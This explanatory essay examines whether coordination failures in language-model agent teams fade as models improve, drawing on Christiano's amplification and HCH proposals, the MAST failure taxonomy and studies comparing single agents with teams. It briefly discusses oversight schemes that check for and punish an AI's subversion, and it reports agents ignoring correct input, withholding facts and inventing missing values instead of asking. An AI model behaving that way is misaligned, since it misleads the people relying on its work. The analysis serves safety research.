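# Do coordination failures in language-model agent teams shrink as the models grow more capable?

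## Amplification trees, agent teams and the question that links them

An agent team is two or more language-model agents that work on one task. Each agent is a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text. It replies in text and can often use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each agent has its own context, which is the text it can read when it decides what to do next. An amplification tree, an older and more abstract idea from AI safety research, is a hierarchy of question-answerers, human or machine, that together answer harder questions than any one of them could. Its proponents meant it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

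In both amplification trees and agent teams, one member splits a problem into parts, others work on the parts without seeing everything the first one saw, and someone combines the results. When this goes wrong in an agent team, the models may not be capable enough yet, in which case better ones should fix the problem. Alternatively, dividing the problem may itself cause the failure, however capable the models are.

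### One question, three subquestions

The ideal case of an amplification tree is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit.

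Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) illustrates one step of this with the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more water-soluble. Suppose that no node in the tree (a node is one person or model answering one question) can answer directly. The top node first asks a helper how to quantify water-solubility, and learns that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. It needs that answer to choose its next questions. It then asks a second helper how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and a third how much sugar does. They answer 360 grams and 2 kilograms, so the top node divides the figures and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

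None of the helpers saw the original question. The one who answered "360 grams" had no idea that sugar came into it.

A helper who finds a subquestion too hard can split it again. In the comments under Christiano's HCH post, a reader called Vaniver gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it, but he could with three lemmas, so he asks a copy of himself for each one. The copy who receives the first lemma needs three smaller lemmas, and a copy further down can prove one of those without help. The results then travel back up. The process ends because each copy answers what it can and passes on only smaller questions. If every copy forwarded its question unchanged, the chain would never end and no one would do any of the work. Vaniver also noted that because messages travel mostly up and down the tree, copies in different branches might prove the same useful lemma thousands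 of times.

Another commenter, cousin_it, proposed limiting such a tree to one day of thought per person, ten queries each and ten levels. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could pass one another pointers (references to work held elsewhere in the tree), but he added that most people were less optimistic. In reply, cousin_it said that one day, the most anyone in the tree has, is not even enough to become fluent in calculus.

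The name "HCH" covers two designs. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable picture of his views, calls the version with isolated nodes "weak HCH". In "strong HCH", the nodes can also talk to each other directly and read and write a shared memory. Zhu warned that most readers took "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. Zhu thought it would be hard for the weak version alone to build up a body of knowledge, as a rocket designer who starts without calculus would have to, but possible for the strong version, though he was unsure of the details.

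### Amplification and distillation

Nobody can run HCH, which needs an unlimited supply of identical people. The scheme that Christiano hoped someone could run goes in rounds.

Amplification starts with a question-answering system A and builds a longer process, A⁺, that can use A any number of times. If the process works well, A⁺ gives better answers than A does alone. The exchange about salt and sugar is an example. In Christiano's set-up, A takes one second and A⁺ may take a day. Distillation then trains a new model to give quickly, by itself, the kind of answer that A⁺ needed all that time to produce. The new model replaces A, and the next round begins.

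Without distillation, the number of nodes grows exponentially. If every node has three subquestions and each round of amplification adds a level, ten rounds need 59,049 nodes in the bottom level alone. With distillation, a node in the tenth round sends its three subquestions to a single trained model that imperfectly reproduces what the nine earlier rounds could do. The new model learns partly by copying answers. As Zhu described it, A⁺ also helps to set its reward, and testers look for situations that might lead it to misbehave.

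Christiano wanted something like this because he saw no good way to write down what a powerful AI system should do. A system that imitates people will not improve on human abilities, and one that takes whatever actions look good to people will not improve on human judgment. A goal simple enough to state exactly, such as minimising the probability that a bridge falls down, leaves out most of what people care about. He chose instead to define a step that improves a policy (a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does) and then repeat that step. This way, he did not have to define a good policy directly.

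The cycle also gives each new model an overseer stronger than itself. According to Zhu, the new model should be stronger than A but much weaker than A⁺. The human at the start may soon be unable to follow what the newest model is doing, but should still manage with a day's work from many copies of the previous model. Full checks take a lot of resources, so A⁺ would carry them out at random and punish any subversion it found very harshly.

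Christiano expected that, under some simplifying assumptions, the amplified process would settle into something very similar to HCH if the rounds continued forever. The tree can't be built, but it matters to the practical proposal because the cycle can't do anything the tree can't. He thought HCH was the best available way to specify what he called "a human's enlightened judgment", though he also said it had plenty of problems. He did not know whether buildable versions would be as capable as the learning algorithms inside them, or whether they would continue to reflect the human's judgment. These two goals conflict somewhat, because a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable.

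### The bureaucracy worry

All of this assumes that A⁺ is better than A at doing what the person at the top wanted. It might not be, just as a large office can be worse than a single employee at doing what the boss wanted.

In the salt and sugar example, the question might come from a cook who wants to know which of the two will leave grit at the bottom of a cold drink. The cook needs to know how fast each dissolves in cold water. The first helper doesn't know about the drink, so it gives the textbook definition of solubility, which concerns how much dissolves in the end. Everything after that is correct but doesn't help the cook, because the purpose of the question was lost on the way down the tree.

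An amplification tree can also combine correct answers wrongly. Hot water dissolves far more sugar than cold water, but temperature makes little difference for salt. If the sugar helper assumes boiling water and the salt helper assumes cold water, each reports a correct figure, but the top node divides two numbers that apply to different temperatures.

In both cases, every helper wanted only to help. The failures happened because a helper lacked context that someone else in the tree had, or made an assumption that nobody else could see. Such failures can occur even in a tree made of copies of one well-meaning person, which should have little of the office politics that people often blame for what goes wrong in bureaucracies.

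In Zhu's larger-scale example, an operator wants YouTube to earn more revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and a second group pursues views competently without understanding their purpose, for instance by counting each view three times. Zhu also addressed the objection that an instruction passed through a hundred layers of well-meaning delegates will reach the last one badly distorted, and agreed that this would happen by default.

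The comparison with a bureaucracy goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had pressed Christiano to say what a large aggregate of small agents would look like. He came away with a picture of people who live for a single day and route questions to one another, while nobody has any concept of the whole. He called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who speaks only English follows rules for shuffling paper, and the room as a whole converses in Chinese. The man does not know what the room is saying, so he cannot use it to express his own wishes.

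Yudkowsky's argument depends on that last point. A node can apply its good intentions only to what it understands. If the tree works out something that no node understands, the nodes' good intentions don't ensure that the tree will use it well. His test case was a set of agents who begin the day with arithmetic, master algebra by evening and then stop for good. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no everyday metaphor to stand in for it. They might do it by blindly operating some larger program, but then their good intentions would no longer apply to the result.

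Christiano posed much the same puzzle in his post on amplification, where he asked how people who have never learned calculus and have one day each could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Probably no single person could understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many of them, and every sentence would still have to be correct. He thought this sounded hard.

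He did not think it hopeless, though. In his replies to Yudkowsky he granted that a collection of well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search for solutions without any of them intending it. But he held that this happens only when some specific pressure in the system pushes towards it, and that one could try to build up the collection without introducing such a pressure. Zhu reported that he also hoped to limit the distortion of instructions with agents that stay aware they may have misunderstood and check with their overseer when unsure. The sugar helper, for example, would ask what temperature the water was.

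This reply depends heavily on how capable the nodes are. A capable helper might well think to ask about the temperature, but it is harder to see what would make the first helper suspect a cold drink, since nothing in the subquestion points to one. A more capable top node might have included the drink in the subquestion, if it could foresee that the detail would matter to another helper's part of the work. The bureaucracy worry depends on how far capability can make up for missing context, and the thought experiments do not settle that.

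Christiano told Yudkowsky that they probably disagreed about the "decomposability of cognitive work", and that he hoped to settle the matter by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and then running tests. Yudkowsky's own example, developing new algorithms, could not be tested because it was far beyond the machine learning systems of the time.

### Agent teams

Such tests have become much easier to run now that language models can plan work and write instructions for each other. Agent teams have two common forms.

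In the first, one agent, the orchestrator, reads the whole task, divides it and writes an assignment for each of several subagents. A subagent typically starts with little in its context besides its assignment. It may work for a long time before returning a result or a short report, and the orchestrator then combines the subagents' work. If the orchestrator knows a fact that a subagent needs but leaves it out of the assignment, the subagent has to guess it, ask for it or find it.

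This is close to a simple form of amplification that Christiano sketched in 2016. A "leader" creates numbered agents, sends questions to them by number, reads their replies and then decides on an action. His next refinement let every agent create agents of its own, which turns the leader and its helpers into a tree.

In the other common structure, the agents are peers who exchange messages, and none of them is in charge of dividing the work. Two agents may each hold half of the information needed for a decision, or one may write a program while the other reviews it. They send messages until they agree or run out of time. Peer teams look more like the strong form of HCH, in which nodes can address each other directly, than the weak form. In either structure, the team may be only prompted, meaning that a general-purpose model gets its role from written instructions and has not been trained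 for that teamwork.

The failures of such teams include derailment, where the work drifts away from the task; ignored input, where an agent receives relevant advice but doesn't use it; and mis-delegation, where a subtask is badly divided from the rest of the work, sent to the wrong agent, or sent without what the recipient needs. If the bureaucracy worry is right, we should expect derailment and mis-delegation as a question passes down a tree. Ignored input is one way answers can be wasted on their way up. The record of an agent team might therefore seem to be the experiment Christiano had in mind, with real nodes in place of imaginary Hughs.

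Both sides of the old argument would expect failures in a weak team, so such failures don't favor either side. A better test is whether the failures fade as the models grow stronger. The amplification cycle replaces its nodes with better ones in every round, so failures that fade with capability would mainly affect the early rounds, although later models would still learn from what the early ones produced. If the failures persist, they would affect the training of every model in the line.

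Agent teams may not resemble amplification trees closely enough for the answer to matter. A team that runs on a few paragraphs of instructions may fail for reasons that would not affect a tree whose members had trained for many rounds on dividing their own work. A team may also succeed because the model in charge could have done the whole task alone, whereas Hugh, in an amplification tree, is assumed to have a question that he cannot answer by himself.

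## Derailment, ignored input and mis-delegation: what counts as a coordination failure

A coordination failure arises when agents divide the work, pass information or combine results, on a task that they could have done with all the information in one place. If three agents share out a calculation and get it wrong because one of them can't do long division, the team has failed, but not because it divided the work. The last condition in the definition is hard to check, because the record of a team's run doesn't show what one agent would have done alone.

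Much of the research on such records starts from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams. A trace is the log of a run, with the agents' messages and actions. The paper sorted what went wrong into 14 failure modes, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

### What the failures look like

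**Derailment** is the drift of a team's work away from its task. In one trace, an agent had to solve a word problem with a partner that ran its code. In the problem, Courtney reported an audience of 48 at a concert, and Kelly thought this was 20% too high. The question was how large the audience was according to Courtney, so the answer, 48, was already in the problem. The agent instead worked out the real audience (40), subtracted it from 48 and answered 8.

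This is derailment rather than a plain mistake because 8 is the right answer to a different question. In another trace, a team only had to find how much a man had spent at a market. It correctly found $4,500, but then went on to give the $5,500 he had left as its final answer.

**Ignored input** occurs when an agent receives relevant information or advice and does not act on it. In one trace, agents had to work out how many more hours a painter needed to finish 12 rooms at seven hours each, with five rooms already painted. One agent calculated 14 hours. A second agent sent it the correct answer, 49, with the working. The first agent checked the working and agreed that 84 minus 35 is 49, but still claimed there was a calculation error and gave 14 as its final answer.

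The closest example of **mis-delegation** (a subtask split off badly, described without what the recipient needs, or given to the wrong agent) is a trace from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. A supervisor holds the user's login details, and a specialist agent operates each app. In one run, the Phone Agent needed the username in a particular format. It didn't tell the supervisor, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins failed repeatedly.

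Cemri and colleagues label this as information withholding by the Phone Agent. It can also be read as mis-delegation, since the supervisor handed over a job without giving the recipient what it needed. Both readings are fair, and the log contains no evidence for choosing between them.

MAST has no mode called mis-delegation. Withholding resembles it when an orchestrator leaves a fact it knows out of an assignment, and failure to ask for clarification resembles it when the recipient of a vague assignment guesses. In another AppWorld run, the Spotify Agent asked the supervisor for an access token, the supervisor searched the stored passwords, and the team ended up using a password as the token. Neither withholding nor failure to ask for clarification covers cases where an agent divides a task badly or sends it to the wrong teammate.

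Few of the agents had the chance to mis-delegate. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with roles and an order of work that their designers fixed in advance, and the mathematics teams only discussed the problem. At most 285 of the 1,642 traces come from frameworks in which an agent could assign work. The absence of a mis-delegation mode therefore doesn't show that orchestrators delegate well.

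### One missing fact, several labels

Suppose a planner makes a bad decision because it doesn't use a fact that a teammate once had. The teammate may have withheld the fact, or the planner may have received it and ignored it. The planner may also have received the fact but lost it when older messages dropped out of its context. To tell these cases apart, an annotator needs the teammate's private reasoning, the messages, and the planner's context at the moment of the decision. The messages alone don't show whether the teammate withheld the fact or forgot it.

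Even with full logs, people can disagree about how to classify a failure. HyperAgent is a framework in which a Planner sends requests to a Navigator, which searches a codebase, and to other agents that edit and run code. In one trace, the Navigator thought of a possible fix for a bug but sent the Planner only the relevant code. Cemri and colleagues label this withholding. In a second trace, on a different bug, the Navigator again worked out a fix and again sent only the location and the code, so the Planner began to investigate what the Navigator already knew. Cemri and colleagues label this one reasoning-action mismatch, meaning that an agent's actions don't follow from its reasoning.

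Withholding and reasoning-action mismatch are hard to tell apart, but withholding makes up 0.85% of MAST's labels and reasoning-action mismatch 13.2%. A modest change in how annotators treat such cases could therefore make withholding look several times more common. One could also argue that the Navigator was not to blame for either failure. Its job was to find code, not to propose fixes, so perhaps whoever defined the role divided the work badly.

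A single exchange can also contain several failures. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a team that was building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and for checks on incomplete files. The tester could read this request but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the reviewer then accepted them. The exchange therefore includes ignored input, derailment and a failed review.

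### Faults that a lone agent also shows

Some of MAST's traces record ordinary mistakes. In one, an agent had to find a missing quiz score from eight known scores and the average of all nine. It answered 130 instead of 60 because it counted ten quizzes. The trace is labelled "no or incomplete verification", which is fair because nobody checked the sum. But the mistake was one agent's miscount, and that agent had all the information it needed.

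Other faults that look like teamwork problems also occur in agents working alone. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of a single agent that diagnosed outages in computer systems. Reasoning-action mismatch, which MAST files under "inter-agent misalignment", appeared in 92% of the failed runs with Kimi-K2, 94% with GPT-OSS-120B and 31% with Gemini-3-Flash, by far the most successful of the three models. If this mismatch became rarer in a team as its models improved, that would be weak evidence about coordination, because its frequency also varies this much between models when the agent works alone.

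Derailment also occurred in about a quarter of Kimi-K2's failed runs, where the agent debugged its own investigation scripts instead of the outage, often after a minor tool error. The same model repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. Some of this repetition was sensible, since an engineer may check a reading several times to see whether a repair has worked.

*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), describes similar behaviour in other agents working alone. On long tasks, web agents lost track of the original objective and got stuck in loops, while coding agents reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed. When a user's request left out a required detail, models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking, which is the single-agent equivalent of failing to ask a teammate.

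Only two of the 14 modes, withheld information and ignored input, require a second agent by definition. Together they make up 2.75% of the labels. Coordination may cause a larger share of the failures, because an agent might repeat a step when a teammate never reported having done it. We can't tell from the label alone why the step was repeated. Running the same task with one agent that has all the information would give much better evidence.

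### How reliable the labels are

To build MAST, six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They began without a list of expected failures, wrote down what they saw, compared notes and stopped when they found no new kinds of failure in further traces.

Three annotators then tested the definitions in three rounds of five traces each, discussing their disagreements and revising the list after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa equals (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is how often annotators agree and c is how often they would agree by chance.

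The kappa of 0.88 comes from a few traces labelled by people who had helped write the definitions. When annotators applied the finished list to two frameworks not used to develop it, kappa was 0.79, which is probably the better guide to how consistently annotators can apply MAST to other frameworks.

People labelled only a small part of the full collection. Cemri and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI model, to label the rest, giving it the definitions and some worked examples. Its labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The accuracy overstates how well o1 detects failures, because most modes are absent from most traces. The reported error rates imply that a judge that always answered "absent" would score about 84%. The model found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked. These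 figures pool all the modes, so they give little idea of how well o1 recognises the rare ones.

Liu and colleagues later gave more reason for caution when they asked a newer model, GPT-5.4, to label 851 of the MAST traces with the original instructions and compared its answers with the published labels. It scored 0.36 on Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all 14 modes equally, however rare they are. Most of the published labels came from o1, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was wrong, but it does suggest that two capable models with the same definitions often disagree about which failures a trace contains. Ignored input and withholding are among the rare modes, where a few disputed cases matter most.

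Other judge models also classify the same reply differently. In one case from *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, a team replied that its tools could not determine a politician's country. One judge model classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact.

### Shares, not rates

These are the published percentages for all 14 modes.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
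|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeys task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys role specification | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | 2.2% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | 0.85% |
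| | Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

The 7.4% in the table is derailment's share of all the failure labels, not the share of runs that derailed. The table's percentages add up to 100.05, which is 100 with some rounding. Because one run can have several labels, per-run rates would add up to 100 only if the average run had exactly one label. The counts that Cemri and colleagues give for part of the collection rule this out. In 400 of the traces, o1 found 1,887 failures, more than all 1,642 traces would contain at one each.

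A failure's share of all labels can stay about the same while the failure itself becomes much rarer, so shares alone can't show whether failures fade. Those 400 traces include 100 runs of MetaGPT with CodeLlama-7b, a small and weak model, and 100 with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Ignored input appeared in 40 of the CodeLlama runs and 12 of the Qwen runs, a fall of 70%. Its share of all labels fell only from 6.9% to 5.6%, because most other failures also became rarer. Reasoning-action mismatch fell slightly, from 18 runs to 16, while its share more than doubled.

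At least one later paper seems to have mistaken MAST's shares for failure rates. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives failure rates "across our trajectories" that match MAST's published shares to the decimal: 1.9% for ignored input, 6.2% for premature termination and 9.1% for incorrect verification. These are probably MAST's own numbers, because different models on different tasks would be very unlikely to produce the same ones.

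### The claim that 79% of failures do not come from the model

A more influential misreading is that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination rather than the underlying model's limits. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) report this as MAST's headline result in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The 79% figure probably comes from an earlier set of category shares, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. The first two add up to 78.7%, while the same two categories add up to 76.6% in the table above.

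MAST has no category for the limits of the model, so annotators could not have attributed any failures to the model, however many it had caused. The exact figure therefore hardly matters. The remaining fifth or so are verification failures, which are no more or less the model's fault than the others.

MAST sorts failures by symptom, and a weak model and a badly organised team can produce the same symptoms. "System design issues" sounds like a cause, but the category includes agents that repeat steps or break the task's instructions. Cemri and colleagues list the limits of the underlying model among the possible reasons for broken instructions, along with poor design and poor prompts. They also say they concentrated on failures where better design could help. They conjecture that better models won't be enough, but the share of failures in each category is not evidence for that.

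A label also doesn't show that the failure did any damage. In a small comparison of successful and failed ChatDev runs, derailment appeared in 10% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Each percentage seems to come from a single run, one of ten successes and one of twenty failures, so the difference is no reason to think derailment helps. Withheld information appeared only in failed runs, and the paper calls it a critical bug, but that finding also seems to rest on a single run in each of two frameworks.

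### Newer models and newer taxonomies

The teams in MAST ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some weaker open models, all now well behind the best. Sebin and colleagues labelled runs from more recent models, but each agent worked alone. Gemini-3-Flash, the stronger model, failed less often than Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and its failed runs averaged 2.6 different failure modes, against 4.7 and 5.3. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applied MAST to teams, but with small open models, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Neither study shows how a team of the strongest 2026 models would score.

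*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) introduces a new classification that sorts failed runs by the stage at which agents failed: establishing the facts (grounding), asking for what they lacked (querying) or using what they had been told (integration). These categories match the distinction between withheld and ignored information more closely than MAST's do.

The largest of the new efforts concerns debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed debates among open models, the largest of them GPT-OSS-120B. Agents in a debate don't divide the work, so mis-delegation hardly arises, but they have many chances to ignore one another's input. In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents failed to correct an error or to keep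 a correction. Unlike MAST's percentages, this figure is the share of failed debates with at least one such failure.

Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Mistakes in reasoning appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, whereas a wrong framing that persisted through the discussion appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. Pitre and colleagues warn against treating any one labelled error as the sole cause of a failure, partly because a debate can go wrong in several connected ways.

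They also changed one feature of the teams at a time on the same questions. Ignored corrections and premature agreement did not change detectably with the number of agents, their roles, or which of the compared models they used. But when the agents could look up documents, the failure rate on two sets of questions requiring several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, and premature agreement became less common. Some of the apparent premature agreement came from a lack of evidence, which would have hampered a lone agent too.

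## What could shrink: the failure rate, the coordination gap or the advantage of using a team

Suppose teams built from a new model fail less often than teams built from the old one. The new model may coordinate better, or it may just be better at the task. To tell which, we need two scores for each model: one for the team, and one for a single agent that has the whole task and all the information. Even then, whether coordination improved can depend on how we compare the scores.

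### One set of scores, several verdicts

Let s be a single agent's score and t the team's score when the same model fills every role. In a made-up example, an older model scores 40% alone and 20% as a team, and a newer one scores 90% alone and 65% as a team.

| Measure | Formula | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team failure rate | 1 − t | 80% | 35% |
| Coordination gap | s − t | 20 points | 25 points |
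| Ratio gap | (s − t) / s | 50% | 28% |
| Log-odds gap | ln[s / (1 − s)] − ln[t / (1 − t)] | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| Ratio of failure rates | (1 − t) / (1 − s) | 1.3 | 3.5 |

The log-odds gap compares odds instead of percentages. The newer model's odds of success are 9 to 1 alone and about 1.9 to 1 in a team, so teamwork cuts them by a factor of 4.8. For the older model the factor is 2.7. The log-odds gap is the natural logarithm of that factor.

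The newer model makes the better team as measured by the failure rate and the ratio gap, but it loses more from teamwork than the older model did on the other three measures. The failure rate matters most to someone who has to use the team, but it is a poor measure of coordination because it would fall even if the newer model were just as bad at teamwork as the older one.

If dividing the work ruins a fixed fraction h of the runs that would have succeeded alone, then t = s(1 − h) and the ratio gap is h. The coordination gap can then grow without teamwork getting worse, because a stronger model has more solo successes to lose. If h stays at 30%, a model that scores 40% alone scores 28% as a team, a gap of 12 points, while a model that scores 90% alone scores 63%, a gap of 27 points. If h never fell, the gap would approach 30 points as the solo baseline approached 100%, and that would be a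 structural floor.

The log-odds gap fits a different assumption, that dividing the work makes every task harder by the same amount. It's unclear which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer probably varies with the task. Readers can still calculate every measure if a study publishes both raw scores.

Results for individual tasks can show coordination failures that the coordination gap hides. The gap equals the share of tasks that only the single agent solves minus the share that only the team solves. If these shares are 12% and 10%, the gap is only 2 percentage points, although up to 12% of the tasks may contain a coordination failure. Some of that 12% will be due to luck, because an agent that fails a task once may pass it on the next attempt.

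### Ceilings and floors

The coordination gap can shrink just because strong models score close to 100%. If teamwork always divides the odds of success by 2.7 (a log-odds gap of 1), a model that scores 50% alone scores 27% as a team, one that scores 90% scores 77%, and one that scores 99% scores 97%. The gap falls from 23 points to 13 and then to 2, though the penalty on the odds stays the same. The smaller gap is a real improvement for anyone with exactly those tasks, but a harder set of tasks would bring the larger gap back.

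A model that scores 5% alone can't lose more than 5 points by working in a team. So on one fixed benchmark, the gap may well rise and then fall as models improve, for reasons that have little to do with teamwork. Comparisons are more informative when the solo baselines are far from both 0% and 100%, or when stronger models get harder tasks so that the solo baselines are similar.

### Ranking the models

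We also have to decide which models count as more capable, and release dates are a poor guide. GPT-5 and its small version, GPT-5 nano, came out together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested each model alone on 20 real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. GPT-5 solved 65% of them and GPT-5 nano solved 5%.

A general index, which averages many benchmarks, works better but can still be misleading. On the index that Kim and colleagues used, GPT-5 mini scores 68 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 55, but Claude solved 75% of the same 20 issues and GPT-5 mini solved 40%. Across the models they tested, the index correlated at only 0.45 with average solo scores on their tasks.

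Measuring a model's capability by its solo score on the same task introduces a bias. Several models might each score exactly 50% in the long run, both alone and as a team. In a short test, a model that gets lucky alone and scores 60% will seem to lose 10 points in a team, while one that is unlucky and scores 40% will seem to gain 10. A plot of the gains against the solo scores would then make teams appear to help weak models and harm strong ones, even though the models are equally capable and teams make no difference to any of them.

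Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, calculate the size of this bias. If β is the true slope of the team's gain against solo ability, and λ is the share of the variation in solo scores that reflects real differences rather than luck, the measured slope tends towards λβ − (1 − λ). With no true relation (β = 0) and λ = 0.8, that value is −0.2. Yang and Shi avoid the bias by measuring each model's solo ability and the team's gain on different tasks, so that luck in the solo scores can flatten a real slope but can't create a false one.

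### The same compute for both sides

A three-round debate among five agents makes about 15 model calls, while a single agent might make one. A single agent would also do better with 15 calls, for instance by answering several times and taking the most common answer. Team advantage is therefore a separate measure, equal to the team's score minus the score of one agent given the same compute. It is positive when the team is worth using.

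*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the difference with results by Choi and colleagues (2025) on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five separate answers 74.7%. The debate was therefore 4.5 points better than a single answer but 3.2 points worse than the vote. The vote also took less computation than the debate, because it needed only the answers that the debaters gave before reading one another's.

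The same paper audits nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study had also tested a vote or something similar. In 53 of these, the team did no better than that alternative. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

No study can match a team and a single agent on every resource. PACE lists reasoning tokens, total tokens (a token is a short piece of text), money, time, the number of separate attempts and calls to outside tools. When only some of these are matched, PACE requires the single-agent baseline to have used at least as much of the chosen resource as the team to support a claim of team advantage, and no more than the team to rule one out.

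The result can depend on which resource is held equal. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so holding total tokens equal would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same instructions several times. Yang and Shi therefore counted only the tokens that agents wrote, including hidden reasoning.

### A shrinking advantage

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) took published results for three teams built on ChatGPT and ran the same designs on a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

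| Tasks and team | ChatGPT: solo, team | Gemini 2.0 Flash: solo, team | Gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval coding, MetaGPT | 67.0%, 87.7% | 90.2%, 93.2% | 20.7 points, then 3.0 |
| MBPP coding, self-collaboration | 52.2%, 68.2% | 79.6%, 80.8% | 16.0 points, then 1.2 |
| GSM8K arithmetic, debate | 77%, 85% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 8 points, then 0.8 |

(Gao and colleagues print the first gain as 10.7 points, but their own scores differ by 20.7.)

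Part of the fall is a ceiling effect, because a team can't add 20 points to a score of 90%. The ceiling doesn't explain all of it, because using a team also cut the single agent's failures by a smaller percentage with the newer model than with the older one. The reduction fell from 63% to 31% on HumanEval and from a third to 6% on MBPP.

The teams that made these gains also used more compute than single agents. On the datasets where Gao and colleagues counted tokens, teams used between 1.2 and 220 times as many input tokens as single agents and between 2 and 22 times as many output tokens. At equal compute, the small gains that remain could easily disappear. An exception to the general pattern was AIME, a set of hard competition problems, on which teams still did consistently better than a single agent.

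### The threshold near 45%

The largest controlled comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as the successor to their 2025 preprint. It covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one structure and one benchmark. The nine models tested, all now well behind the best models, came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable from each company were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

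Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, which Kim and Liu (2026) describe in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. In independent teams, the agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step combines their answers. Centralised teams have an orchestrator and subagents, while decentralised teams consist of peers. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also let the subagents exchange some messages.

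The table gives average scores over all the models that Kim and colleagues tried on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Solo | Centralised team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 35% | 63% | 63% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | 35% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 66% (decentralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52% | 51% | 51% (hybrid) |
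| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | 35% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 35% (hybrid) |

In Finance Agent, subagents could study company filings, news and business operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. When a team did the task, the orchestrator assigned one subagent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third subagent did necessary work.

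Kim and colleagues tried to predict such results with a regression on the model's general index, the number of tools, the solo baseline and several measurements of the team's behaviour. The regression has a positive term for the number of agents (+0.040) and a negative term that reduces this effect as the solo baseline rises (−0.236). The two cancel when the solo baseline is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. Above that threshold, the regression predicts that extra agents lower the score.

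The threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the +0.040 runs from −0.074 to +0.155, so even if the −0.236 is exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average solo baseline to 0.7 above it. The −0.236 is also doubtful. Its p-value is 0.004 if every configuration is independent evidence, but configurations on the same benchmark have a lot in common, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.105.

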